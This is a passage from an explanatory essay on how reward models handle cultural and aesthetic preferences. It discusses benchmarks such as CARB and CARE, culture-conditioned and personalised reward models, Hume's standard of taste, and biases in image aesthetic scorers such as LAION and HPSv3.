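or 1% of the variation in choices. Guessing a person's choice from their country would be right only 55% of the time. Yet the majorities favour different posters, and a survey of a few thousand people would detect the difference easily. Prolific found something similar in its own data. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the Claude Opus and GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

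An average over all topics can also hide a large difference on a few of them. Suppose that 90% of people in one culture prefer the religious condolence message, that 10% do in another culture of equal size, and that the two cultures agree about everything else. Culture would explain 64% of the variation in choices about condolences. But if only one request in 50 were for a condolence message, the average across all requests would be a little over 1%.

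Prolific's finding is therefore consistent with Meta's. Meta found wide differences within countries and very similar distributions across them, which fits the idea that nationality is a poor guide to an individual's preferences. Meta found more disagreement between people than Prolific did, probably because its researchers had chosen responses that expressed opposing values. Prolific says that people mostly agree on which response is better, but its participants were comparing the ordinary output of different models, which probably differed more in quality than in values. If all the models write secular condolences, for example, a devout person and an atheist can easily agree on the best one.

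Prolific also compared only two wealthy, mainly English-speaking countries, and religion was not among the four characteristics in its main claim. For a condolence message, a person's religion is likely to matter much more than whether they live in Britain or America.

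## How well do reward models judge culture-specific cases, and does naming the culture help?

Developers normally build a reward model from a language model already trained on text, much of it about how people live, so it may score answers about Thai manners well even if no Thai annotators contributed preference data. Since 2025, several teams have tested reward models on such questions. They have also trained models on culture-specific examples, sometimes naming the culture whose standard the model should apply. The extra training usually helps, but there is little evidence on whether naming the culture helps by itself.

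### A test of ten cultures

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions with four responses each. One response counts as correct, so guessing would score 25%. The questions cover everyday customs, values, idioms and safety, and the safety questions come from collections of toxic text. The benchmark's "ten cultures" are ten languages, so American and British culture share one label, for example, as do Saudi Arabian, Iraqi and Jordanian culture.

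The researchers tested conventional reward models, which give each response a score, and generative reward models, which are language models that read the responses and state which is best. These are the percentages that four of the leading models got right:

| Reward model | Type | English | German | Thai | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 71.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
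| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 71.5 | 85.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Conventional | 75.9 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Conventional | 77.5 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Qwen3 had the highest average of any model, and Skywork had the highest of any conventional model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

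The conventional models did better than the generative ones in English but worse in most other languages. INF-ORM scored 13 points lower in Vietnamese than in English. We would expect this if conventional models depend heavily on preference data, which is mostly in English. Another explanation for the English results, offered by Zhang and colleagues, is that the generative models had no consistent criterion for choosing among several good answers to the questions about idioms.

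Models of both types did well on safety. They found values the hardest, and their scores on values also varied the most between cultures.

To test whether CARB scores predict training results, the researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model. Reward models with higher CARB scores tended to produce language models that did better on other cultural tests (r² above 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated from English, barely predicted performance on those tests (r² below 0.1).

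### Who decided which answers were correct?

No local person chose the correct responses in CARB. For the questions about customs, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions from reference texts, such as entries in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. Their instructions gave the example "What should someone do before entering a Japanese home?"

Strong language models then wrote the correct responses using the relevant reference text. For the wrong responses, the researchers gave language models a text about another culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China. They used software to compare the responses with the proper reference text, and kept correct responses only if they were similar to it and wrong ones only if they were not.

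A "correct" response is therefore one that agrees with a written description of the culture. Three annotators checked 200 questions per culture and agreed with each other more than 80% of the time. But the researchers had told them to read the source material first to gain local knowledge, so their agreement doesn't show that people in Thailand or Jordan would choose the same responses.

This makes CARB mainly a test of whether a reward model can recognise an accurate report about a culture. Recognising one is valuable, but easier than choosing between two condolence messages that would each suit somebody in the same town. It is also easier when the question names the country, as the one about the Japanese home does, but a user who asks for a condolence message may give no such clue.

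CARB's method suits customs better than values. It takes its value questions from the World Values Survey and has one correct response for each, although people in the same country answer that survey differently. Some of the low scores on values may come from this disagreement rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

### Do the scores depend on what a response recommends?

A reward model could also do well on CARB for the wrong reasons. Suppose a correct response is "In Japan, take your shoes off before entering the house." The score should fall sharply if someone edits this to "In Japan, keep your shoes on", but hardly change if they delete "In Japan" or only reword the sentence.

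Zhang and colleagues made changes of this kind to 300 responses from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the benchmark and measured the effect on ten reward models' scores. For three models, all among the most accurate on CARB, changing the recommended behaviour had the largest effect. The other seven models' scores depended more on superficial changes: removing the name of the culture, rewording the response, and translating it into another language.

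Translating an answer isn't always a superficial change, since someone who asks in Arabic has good reason to dislike an answer in Spanish. But a reward model that responds more to rewording than to a reversal of the advice is hard to defend. A chatbot trained with such a model might learn to mention Japan more often without giving better advice about it.

### Values that come from the underlying language model

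The language model a reward model is built on also affects its values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 variations on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which earlier research had put to ten reward models. Half of the variations were about the worst thing ever. The researchers then compared how reward models ranked words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as freedom, success and ability, and with "communion", such as love, family and friendship.

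When the prompt asked for something good, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Google's Gemma did. The top ten answers of Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those of Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

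The language models already differed in this way before any reward training. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma to communion words.

To find out whether preference data could remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models with identical settings. They used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. With the Skywork data, the gap narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through training. The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap.

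Even after training on 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma models. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to keep some of the original language model's abilities and may have kept its leanings too.

PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons worldwide. A reward model trained on the few from one small country is likely to keep much of its base model's preferences. However, the Skywork and Unified Feedback comparisons were not specifically about freedom or love, and a smaller set aimed at one value might have more effect. The study also measured rankings of single words, not agreement with any national culture, so it doesn't show that Llama suits one country and Gemma another.

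### Adding the culture to the formula

A conditional reward model gives each response a score r(x, y, c), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is the culture whose standard applies. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a preferred to b, given x and c) = σ(r(x, a, c) − r(x, b, c)).

In the earlier example, two cultures want opposite condolence messages, and pooling their judgements gives a 58–42 split in favour of the religious one. A reward model trained on the pooled data therefore scores the religious message ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 higher than the secular one for everybody. Judges apply their own culture's standard with 90% accuracy, so a model conditioned on culture can learn a difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in favour of the religious message in the first culture and the secular message in the second. Choosing the higher-scoring message then matches 90% of people's choices instead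 of 58%.

The label helps only if it changes how responses score relative to one another. If the model adds 1 to every score when c is "Brazil", the ranking stays the same.

A developer can write the score as a shared part plus a cultural adjustment:

r(x, y, c) = r₀(x, y) + d(x, y, c).

The value of d should be close to zero in every culture for the boiling point of water, but it may be large for condolences. If training keeps d small unless a culture's choices clearly require otherwise, a culture with few annotators can rely on the shared part, r₀, for everything it has in common with the others. But r₀ mostly reflects the larger cultures, and a small culture may not have enough data to show where it differs from them.

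Developers have named the culture in the model's input, trained a separate model for each country, or left the model to infer the culture from the question.

### Writing down the criteria first

Zhang and colleagues' method, Think-as-Locals, leaves the model to infer the culture. A generative reward model reads a question and two responses, writes the criteria it will use to judge cultural appropriateness, and then gives its verdict. During reinforcement learning, the model receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a reward that depends on how much its criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict.

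The training data included a general multilingual preference dataset, a culture-specific one called CARE, and examples the researchers prepared. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 62.6% to 78.8%. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version rose from 71.4% to 84.3%, compared with 76.0% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

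Most of this improvement probably came from the data. The researchers also tested RM-R1, an existing reward model of the smaller size that reasons before it judges. The released version scored 54.6%, and retraining it on their data raised its score to 75.5%, a gain of about 21 points. Think-as-Locals scored only 3.3 points higher than the retrained RM-R1.

### How much can a small dataset do?

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that a modest amount of culture-specific data can help. They collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and had native speakers rate nine language models' answers from 1 to 10. They then trained language models on these preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o graded the resulting models' answers out of 10 by comparing each with a human reference.

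Training on CARE raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Chinese questions from 3.8 to 4.9, while training on two general preference datasets gave scores of 4.2 and 3.3. In Japanese, the same model scored 3.1 with CARE and 2.5 with a general dataset that had about 17 times as many pairs. In Arabic, one of the general datasets worked as well as CARE for Llama. Mistral 7B hardly improved on Chinese questions with CARE, from 3.5 to 3.6. Guo and colleagues conclude that a language model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference data can help it much.

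Because the dataset is small, very few people also represent each culture. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators prepared the questions and rated the answers. Other native speakers rated a sample, and their ratings closely matched the annotators', with correlations of about 0.9. But high agreement was much easier to get because the researchers had deliberately left out subjects on which people's views diverge, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified.

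One of their questions is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and a good answer is that some do and many don't. A model can learn from this how to describe disagreement within a culture fairly, but not which dish to recommend to a particular Chinese user.

An experiment with Llama offers some hope for groups with little data. Guo and colleagues kept the number of training pairs constant and varied the cultures they covered. On questions about Chinese culture, training on pairs about China gave a score of 4.87, pairs about other cultures gave 4.69, and an even mixture gave 4.94. For Arab culture, the corresponding scores were 3.51, 2.98 and 3.54. The mixture's advantage is too small to mean much, but replacing half the local examples with foreign ones apparently did not lower the scores.

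### A separate model for each country

The correct answers in CARB come from reference texts, and CARE avoids controversy. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) instead used the choices that PRISM's participants made in their own conversations, many of which were about contentious subjects. They trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain as representing majority opinion, and most other countries because too few people had taken part.

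Their method, known as SCPO, starts with a "global" reward model that others have trained on broad preference data. For each choice made by, say, a Chilean participant, it works as follows:

1. The global model scores the response that the Chilean chose and the one they rejected.
2. In the basic version, the developer discards the pair if the global model also favours the chosen response, since the model has little to learn from it.
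3. The developer gives each remaining pair a weight, which is smaller the more strongly the global model disagrees with the Chilean.
4. The developer trains a copy of the global model on the weighted pairs.

In the basic version, a pair on which the global model disagrees has a weight of e^(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the global model's score. The weight is 0.82 if the rejected response scored 0.2 higher, and 0.05 if it scored 3 higher.

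Oh and colleagues tried this with a small, older reward model from OpenAssistant and a newer one called Tülu 3. The table gives the percentage of choices that each version predicted correctly, averaged over the seven countries:

| Version | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, with no country data | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary training on all of the country's choices | 62.1 | 62.9 |
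| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| SCPO, discarding and weighting | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| SCPO, discarding and weighting, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 61.8 |

For OpenAssistant, country data added 3.6 points and SCPO added up to 1.3 more. The largest gain over ordinary training was 6.7 points, in Mexico. For Tülu 3, no version beat the global model by more than half a point.

Even the OpenAssistant gains may have little to do with nationality. PRISM's conversations differ from the global model's training data, so training on almost any of them might have helped. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on the same number of PRISM choices from other countries, so we can't use them to measure the value of the label.

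Countries with few participants are also hard to evaluate. The researchers set aside 15% of participants for testing, which would be four or five people in a country with 30 participants. A few unusual people could easily move a country's score by several points.

A more basic problem with SCPO's weights is that the method learns least from the choices on which a culture differs most from the majority. Oh and colleagues reduce the influence of large disagreements because they think these are more likely to be errors or extreme views, and because they want each country's model to keep widely shared values. That is sensible if annotators are careless. But if a devout Chilean wants a condolence message that promises prayers, and the global model strongly favours a secular one, SCPO will treat the choice as suspect and learn very little from it.

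The researchers also tested the OpenAssistant models on only the pairs where people from the country had disagreed with the global model. The tuned version of SCPO predicted 29% of these choices, against 27% with ordinary training, so it disagreed with the participant on most of the pairs where nationality could have made a difference. However, Oh and colleagues warn that a higher figure isn't necessarily better, since some of these choices may be mistakes.

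SCPO did better on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. The similarity between the model's scores for the answers and the shares of people who chose them rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, averaged over Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. This average probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel, where SCPO had not beaten ordinary training.

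### Does a country label stereotype people?

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating countries as units may obscure the views of minorities within them. For example, suppose that 70% of people in one country and 30% in another prefer the religious condolence message, and that the countries are of equal size. Sending each country its majority's choice satisfies 70% of people overall, compared with 50% for sending either message to everyone without a country label, but 30% of people in each country still get the message they don't prefer.

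That is a large improvement on average. But the secular 30% in the first country will now receive a religious message every time, because they live among devout people. If the pooled system favoured the secular message, the label makes them worse off. It can do the same to people whose culture doesn't follow borders, such as a Mexican family in Canada. Meta's survey found that values varied widely within each of five countries but were distributed similarly across them, so on many everyday requests the label would bring little benefit to offset this harm.

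A more specific label reduces the problem. "Catholic family in Chile" is better than "Chile" for choosing a condolence message, but fewer annotators will match a more specific label.

### Learning etiquette from written norms

One response to the lack of data is to have an AI system make the judgements. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model whose input includes the culture, a social situation, a question and an answer. They started with 1,629 written norms from existing datasets and used language models to turn them into situations where a norm matters but nobody states it. After several rounds of automatic checking and revision, they had 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures, or about 220 per culture.

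Various language models answered the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, using the written norm as a reference. Yuan and colleagues turned these grades into pairs of better and worse answers and trained their reward models on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is standard in preference learning. The preferences, however, came from an AI system applying written norms. On a sample of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's grades agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another.

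The researchers then tested the model by best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. On 222 held-out questions, answers chosen at random received an average grade of 3.60. Choosing from 16 answers, the best general reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, raised the average to 3.83. CRISP's model raised it to 3.92 with only 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol graded both the training data and this test, so CRISP's model may have an advantage because it learned that grader's tendencies.

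CultureForest, a benchmark with its own grading method, is a more independent test. Choosing answers at random scored 56.9, and CRISP's larger model scored 60.2. All seven general reward models did worse than random, and all did slightly worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8.

An example about a farewell party at a German workplace suggests why. The norm is for the departing employee to open their gift in front of everyone. One answer recommends doing so, and another recommends thanking everybody warmly and opening the gift later in private. CRISP scored the first answer higher, but general reward models gave the higher score to the second, which is equally polite but breaks the norm.

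The experiment shows that training on cultural norms can help a small reward model choose better answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of naming the culture, because the main tests never compare the same CRISP model with and without the name. The name could matter a lot in the German example, since waiting to open a gift might be right somewhere else. The model may instead have learned mainly to use clues in the situation.

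CRISP applies cultural norms much as a person might follow the rules in an etiquette book without sharing them. This is useful to a visitor who wants to avoid giving offence. But a shy German employee may have good reason to open the gift at home, and Yuan and colleagues caution against using the norms to make assumptions about individuals.

### Modelling individuals instead

Some researchers avoid cultural labels by learning each user's preferences from that user's choices. Oh and colleagues describe PAL, a 2025 method that represents each user as a weighted combination of a few typical sets of preferences. PAL learns these sets from everybody's data, so it can adapt to a new user from only a few examples.

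A simplified example shows why a few choices may be enough. Suppose every user is either devout or secular. Devout users choose the religious message over the secular one 90% of the time, and secular users do so 10% of the time. A new user comes from the country where 70% are devout. If they choose a secular message once, the probability that they are devout falls from 70% to about 21%. A second secular choice lowers it to about 3%, so two relevant choices are enough to outweigh the country label.

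This is a good reply to the stereotyping objection, and it also helps people who belong to several cultures. But a new user has made no choices yet, and someone who has only asked for recipes and help with spreadsheets has revealed little about their religion. Until a system has better evidence, it has to fall back on a group average or ask the user.

Oh and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial data or on people's choices between images, and have reported averages over users rather than results for each population. A method could therefore do well on average but predict a small group's choices badly.

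Condolence messages also pose a difficulty that more data about the user would not remove. The user's past choices show what the user likes, but the message is for a bereaved family. An atheist writing to a devout colleague may want a message that promises prayers, or at least one that doesn't avoid the subject. A personalised reward model that had learned the atheist's tastes perfectly could still choose the wrong message unless the request included something about the family.

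## Can pooled ratings capture taste?

Researchers can build a test of etiquette from written rules, such as when to open a present at a German farewell party, but they have no such reference for judging concert posters. Developers of text-to-image generators instead ask people to rate or compare pictures, pool the results and train a model to predict them. Whether this captures taste depends partly on whose ratings should count, a question philosophers debated long before these datasets existed.

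### Hume's critics

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known answer in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects, but he didn't think everyone's taste was equally good. He wrote that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

David Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a few people can be right when everyone else is wrong. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Their companions laugh at both. When they empty the barrel, they find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

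Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. He thought such critics were rare. If 10 of 1,000 equally weighted raters were such critics, they would contribute 1% of the result. Cultural consensus theory gives more weight to raters who agree with the others, which might reduce the critics' share further, since good critics can disagree with everyone, including each other, as Hume's two wine tasters did.

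Hume also treated lasting appeal as evidence of a work's quality. His example was Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London 2,000 years later, long after any local fashion or personal influence had disappeared. A dataset collected over a few months can't show whether a work's appeal will last.

### Where critics come from

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that critics are products of their time and class. He drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. Asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, manual workers tended to choose a sunset or a first communion, while highly educated people were more willing to say that cabbages or tree bark could. Bourdieu thought family and school teach some people to admire form over subject matter, and that this taste marks them out as superior. On his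 account, a critic who seems unprejudiced may only share the prejudices of the people who decide who counts as a critic.

One of Hume's own examples supports the objection. He thought nobody could sensibly call John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, equal to the essayist Joseph Addison, any more than they could call Ogilby equal to Milton. He meant that Addison was far better, but many later critics would rank Bunyan higher.

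However, the social origin of a taste doesn't show that it is mistaken. Music lessons cost money, but they help people hear wrong notes. Expertise seems most trustworthy where experts can point to a fact that others can check, such as a misspelt word on a poster. There may be no such fact about the poster's colours, and if two experts disagree about those, perhaps neither is mistaken.

### The same songs in eight worlds

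Even people who share a culture may agree partly because of luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in what is usually called the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it.

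The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only the names of the songs and bands. They assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the same market could develop separately in each world.

The worlds produced different hits. In an example Watts later gave, "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Still, the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

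Annotators usually judge alone, like the independent listeners in the experiment, so this kind of influence need not enter a preference dataset directly. It could still enter through the annotators' upbringing. If they grew up with one style of poster because a few early examples became popular by chance, they may all prefer that style without having copied one another. The experiment only suggests this possibility, because it measured downloads over a short period rather than lasting tastes. Training on likes or download counts is a more immediate problem, because people often see those numbers before they choose.

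### How one aesthetic score was made

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a model that scores images according to how much people would like them on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, released it in 2022. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that the predictor had selected, and researchers also use it to evaluate generated images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, investigated where its ratings came from:

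| Source of ratings | Images | Average ratings per image | Who supplied the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210 | Users of an English-language photography competition site, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor by himself and weighted the three datasets according to his "subjective taste".

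Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. None of the 68,618 images from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, Greek and Roman, ancient West Asian, and African, ancient American and Oceanian art reached the threshold.

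The researchers also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Realistic cityscapes, portraits and landscapes scored highest. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of Dalí's 479 scored that high.

Most of these results are what we would expect given who supplied the ratings. About 60% of the training images came from photography competitions, whose members were probably mostly Western, so it isn't surprising that the predictor gives higher scores to pictures that resemble good photographs. To explain the result for Japanese prints, Taylor and colleagues point out that Western artists have been fascinated by Eastern art for centuries. But they inferred these causes from records of how LAION made the predictor. Testing them would require training the same model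 on other people's ratings.

The museum results also don't separate the effect of culture from the effect of medium. Greek and Roman art, a major part of the Western tradition, had the lowest median score of any department, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects from any culture. A better test of cultural bias would compare works in a similar medium from different cultures, such as Persian miniatures and European portraits.

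The predictor learned only from average ratings, which also hid how much the raters disagreed. The AVA dataset included the full spread of votes, and its photographs with more disagreement tended to be unconventional.

### Asking for an unconventional picture

Someone who asks for a murky, blurred or frightening picture has said how the result should be judged. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether image reward models respect such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI system add features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting. An image generator then made one picture from the original caption and another from the altered one. The reward model received the altered caption and both pictures, and should have given the second picture the higher score. Another AI system judged which picture better matched the altered caption, and its ratings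 agreed closely with people's.

PickScore, one of the reward models, chose correctly 85% of the time, but HPSv3 was correct only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and has no training on preferences, scored 91%. Since several of the reward models started from CLIP, the preference training probably caused much of the loss in accuracy, though PickScore's result suggests that the loss need not be large.

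HPSv3 also did badly with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look sad, afraid or angry. When the caption described anger, HPSv3 gave the angry picture the higher score only 19% of the time.

The researchers also found that Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical AI-generated pictures score 10 to 15. This gap is striking but weak evidence, because preference data don't determine how scores for different requests compare. A more convincing test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or extreme exposure. For each photograph, an image generator made a clean picture of the same subject, and HPSv3 scored both against a caption that asked for the effect. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average.

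According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers tried to find good raters by accepting only annotators who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time. This resembles Hume's approach, but the developers then kept only comparisons where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. A divisive poster would rarely pass that filter, even if the best critics admired it.

Guo and colleagues accept that an image generator can reasonably produce conventionally attractive pictures when the user expresses no preference. But if someone asks for a blurred photograph, a sharp one is wrong. All the requests in their main test were for unconventional pictures, so the test can't show how often a reward model correctly penalises unwanted blur.

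### Attractive faces

Raters may also answer a different question from the one the developer asked. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces after being told that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

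Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from the participants' rankings. Attractive AI-generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. Attractive real faces led less attractive AI-generated ones by only about 12 points.

To test whether reward models had learned the same habit, the researchers took 100 portraits and used software to vary 40 features one at a time, including attractiveness, age and face shape. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five reward models. The table compares those correlations with the results for unconventional requests.

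| Reward model | Matched the unconventional request (Guo and colleagues) | Correlation of score with attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 85% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.30 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.52 |

PickScore usually followed unconventional requests but strongly favoured attractive faces, so fixing a model's resistance to unconventional requests may not remove its bias towards attractive faces, or vice versa. ImageReward was the least affected by attractiveness. Its annotators' instructions emphasised accuracy and fidelity over personal preference, which may be why.

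A user can't always avoid the bias by asking for something else. Using HPSv2.1 to improve pictures of "an unattractive face" raised the average attractiveness of one generator's pictures from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers partly corrected the bias by estimating how attractive a face is and adjusting the score accordingly. For HPSv3 and pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. But the adjustment needs a measure of attractiveness, which also depends on somebody's taste.

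### What pooled ratings get right

Ordinary raters agree quite well about some pictures, and averaging their ratings removes many individual errors. In the Music Lab experiment, the pooled choices of independent listeners were a fair guide to which songs would do very well or very badly in the eight worlds. A developer who has to sort a billion pictures also needs a cheap method, and no panel of critics could look at them all.

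*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) provides evidence of both the strengths and the limits of pooled ratings. Researchers had image generators make pictures of subjects such as food, clothing and weddings in six countries, then had editing models revise each picture five times to represent the country and period better. Seventeen people, each with inside knowledge of one of the countries, rated pictures of that country from 1 to 5 for image quality and for how well they represented the culture. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

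An automatic aesthetic score (a different model from LAION's) correlated strongly with these human ratings, at 0.78, compared with 0.42 for a standard measure of how well a picture matches its caption. But as the edits made the pictures worse, the aesthetic score often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when people's ratings had fallen to 1.0. The researchers concluded that the score detects general visual decline but not the loss of cultural authenticity.

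That explanation is plausible, since a picture of a Korean wedding can be well lit and nicely composed while everybody in it wears the wrong clothes. But because the human rating combined quality with cultural representation, the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to culture. Some of the gap may only reflect that people gave low scores more readily than the model did.

### What do experts add?

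If Hume was right, a developer should get better data by asking experts. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional designers to judge posters, flyers, logos and other designs made by four image generators. Five designers judged each set by criteria such as colour harmony, visual hierarchy and whether the text was correct. The researchers work for Lica World and Contra, two companies in the design business, and recruited the designers through Contra's network.

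The designers agreed only modestly. Zhu and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people rank everything identically and 0 on average when they rank at random. The chance that two people choose the same design from a pair is (1 + τ)/2, which comes to 58% on average over all nine criteria. It was 55% for colour harmony. Agreement was highest, at 61%, on whether a design contained the right text, the closest of the criteria to the key in Hume's barrel because it can be checked directly.

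By the same measure, ordinary raters comparing photo-style pictures in HPSv2's test data agreed 65% of the time. But the two groups were judging different things, and it is easier to agree about a hand with six fingers than about the spacing of a headline. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary people have more reliable taste than designers.

Existing models predicted the designers' majority choices poorly. HPSv2.1 was right 54.3% of the time, the LAION predictor 49.9%, and six general models that can interpret images between 50.9% and 53.9%. A small model trained on TASTE reached 61.1% on designs outside its training data, but the researchers used those same results to pick it as the best of several versions. Expert data therefore seem to contain something that existing reward models have not learned.

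It is difficult to say how much better a model could do. Zhu and colleagues suggest a benchmark of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of a single designer. In fact, it is the average share of the five designers who were on the majority side, and each designer helped to form that majority. Five people tossing coins would average

(20/32 × 60%) + (10/32 × 80%) + (2/32 × 100%) = 69%,

since they would split 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 with those probabilities. The 74.1% is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

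Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers did not belong to factions with different tastes. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and found no more than random choices would produce. But this test can miss a simple division. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite ranking, the majority always follows the three and no cycle appears. Such complete opposition would have made τ negative, and τ was positive, but the designers could still be divided more mildly. It is therefore still unclear whether a single model could serve all designers.

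Expert labels can also look better than they are. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the company Chance AI in which three experts compared 250 pairs of pictures, brand designs, books and technical designs. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program could have reached that score by always choosing the first item, or 91.2% by using a clue in the file names. The experts agreed on every pair of books, brand designs and technical designs, but those pairs were so easy that all five AI models tested also got every one right, even after the researchers shuffled the order.

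### Shared, local and personal taste

Hume expected even good critics to disagree about some things. One reason was temperament, and he suggested that a man might prefer the love poet Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and the historian Tacitus at 50. Another was that customs differ between eras and countries. He thought both kinds of difference were often blameless, and that looking for a standard to settle them would be pointless.

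A conditional reward model can split a score into a part shared across cultures and an adjustment for each culture. Suppose that, averaged equally over two cultures, people rate a sparse concert poster 0.5 points above a crowded one. If the adjustment to this lead is +1 point in the first culture and −1 point in the second, people in the first prefer the sparse poster by 1.5 points and people in the second prefer the crowded one by 0.5. One person's rating also reflects random error and how far their own taste departs from their culture's.

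If 80% of the raters come from the first culture, the pooled lead is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.1.

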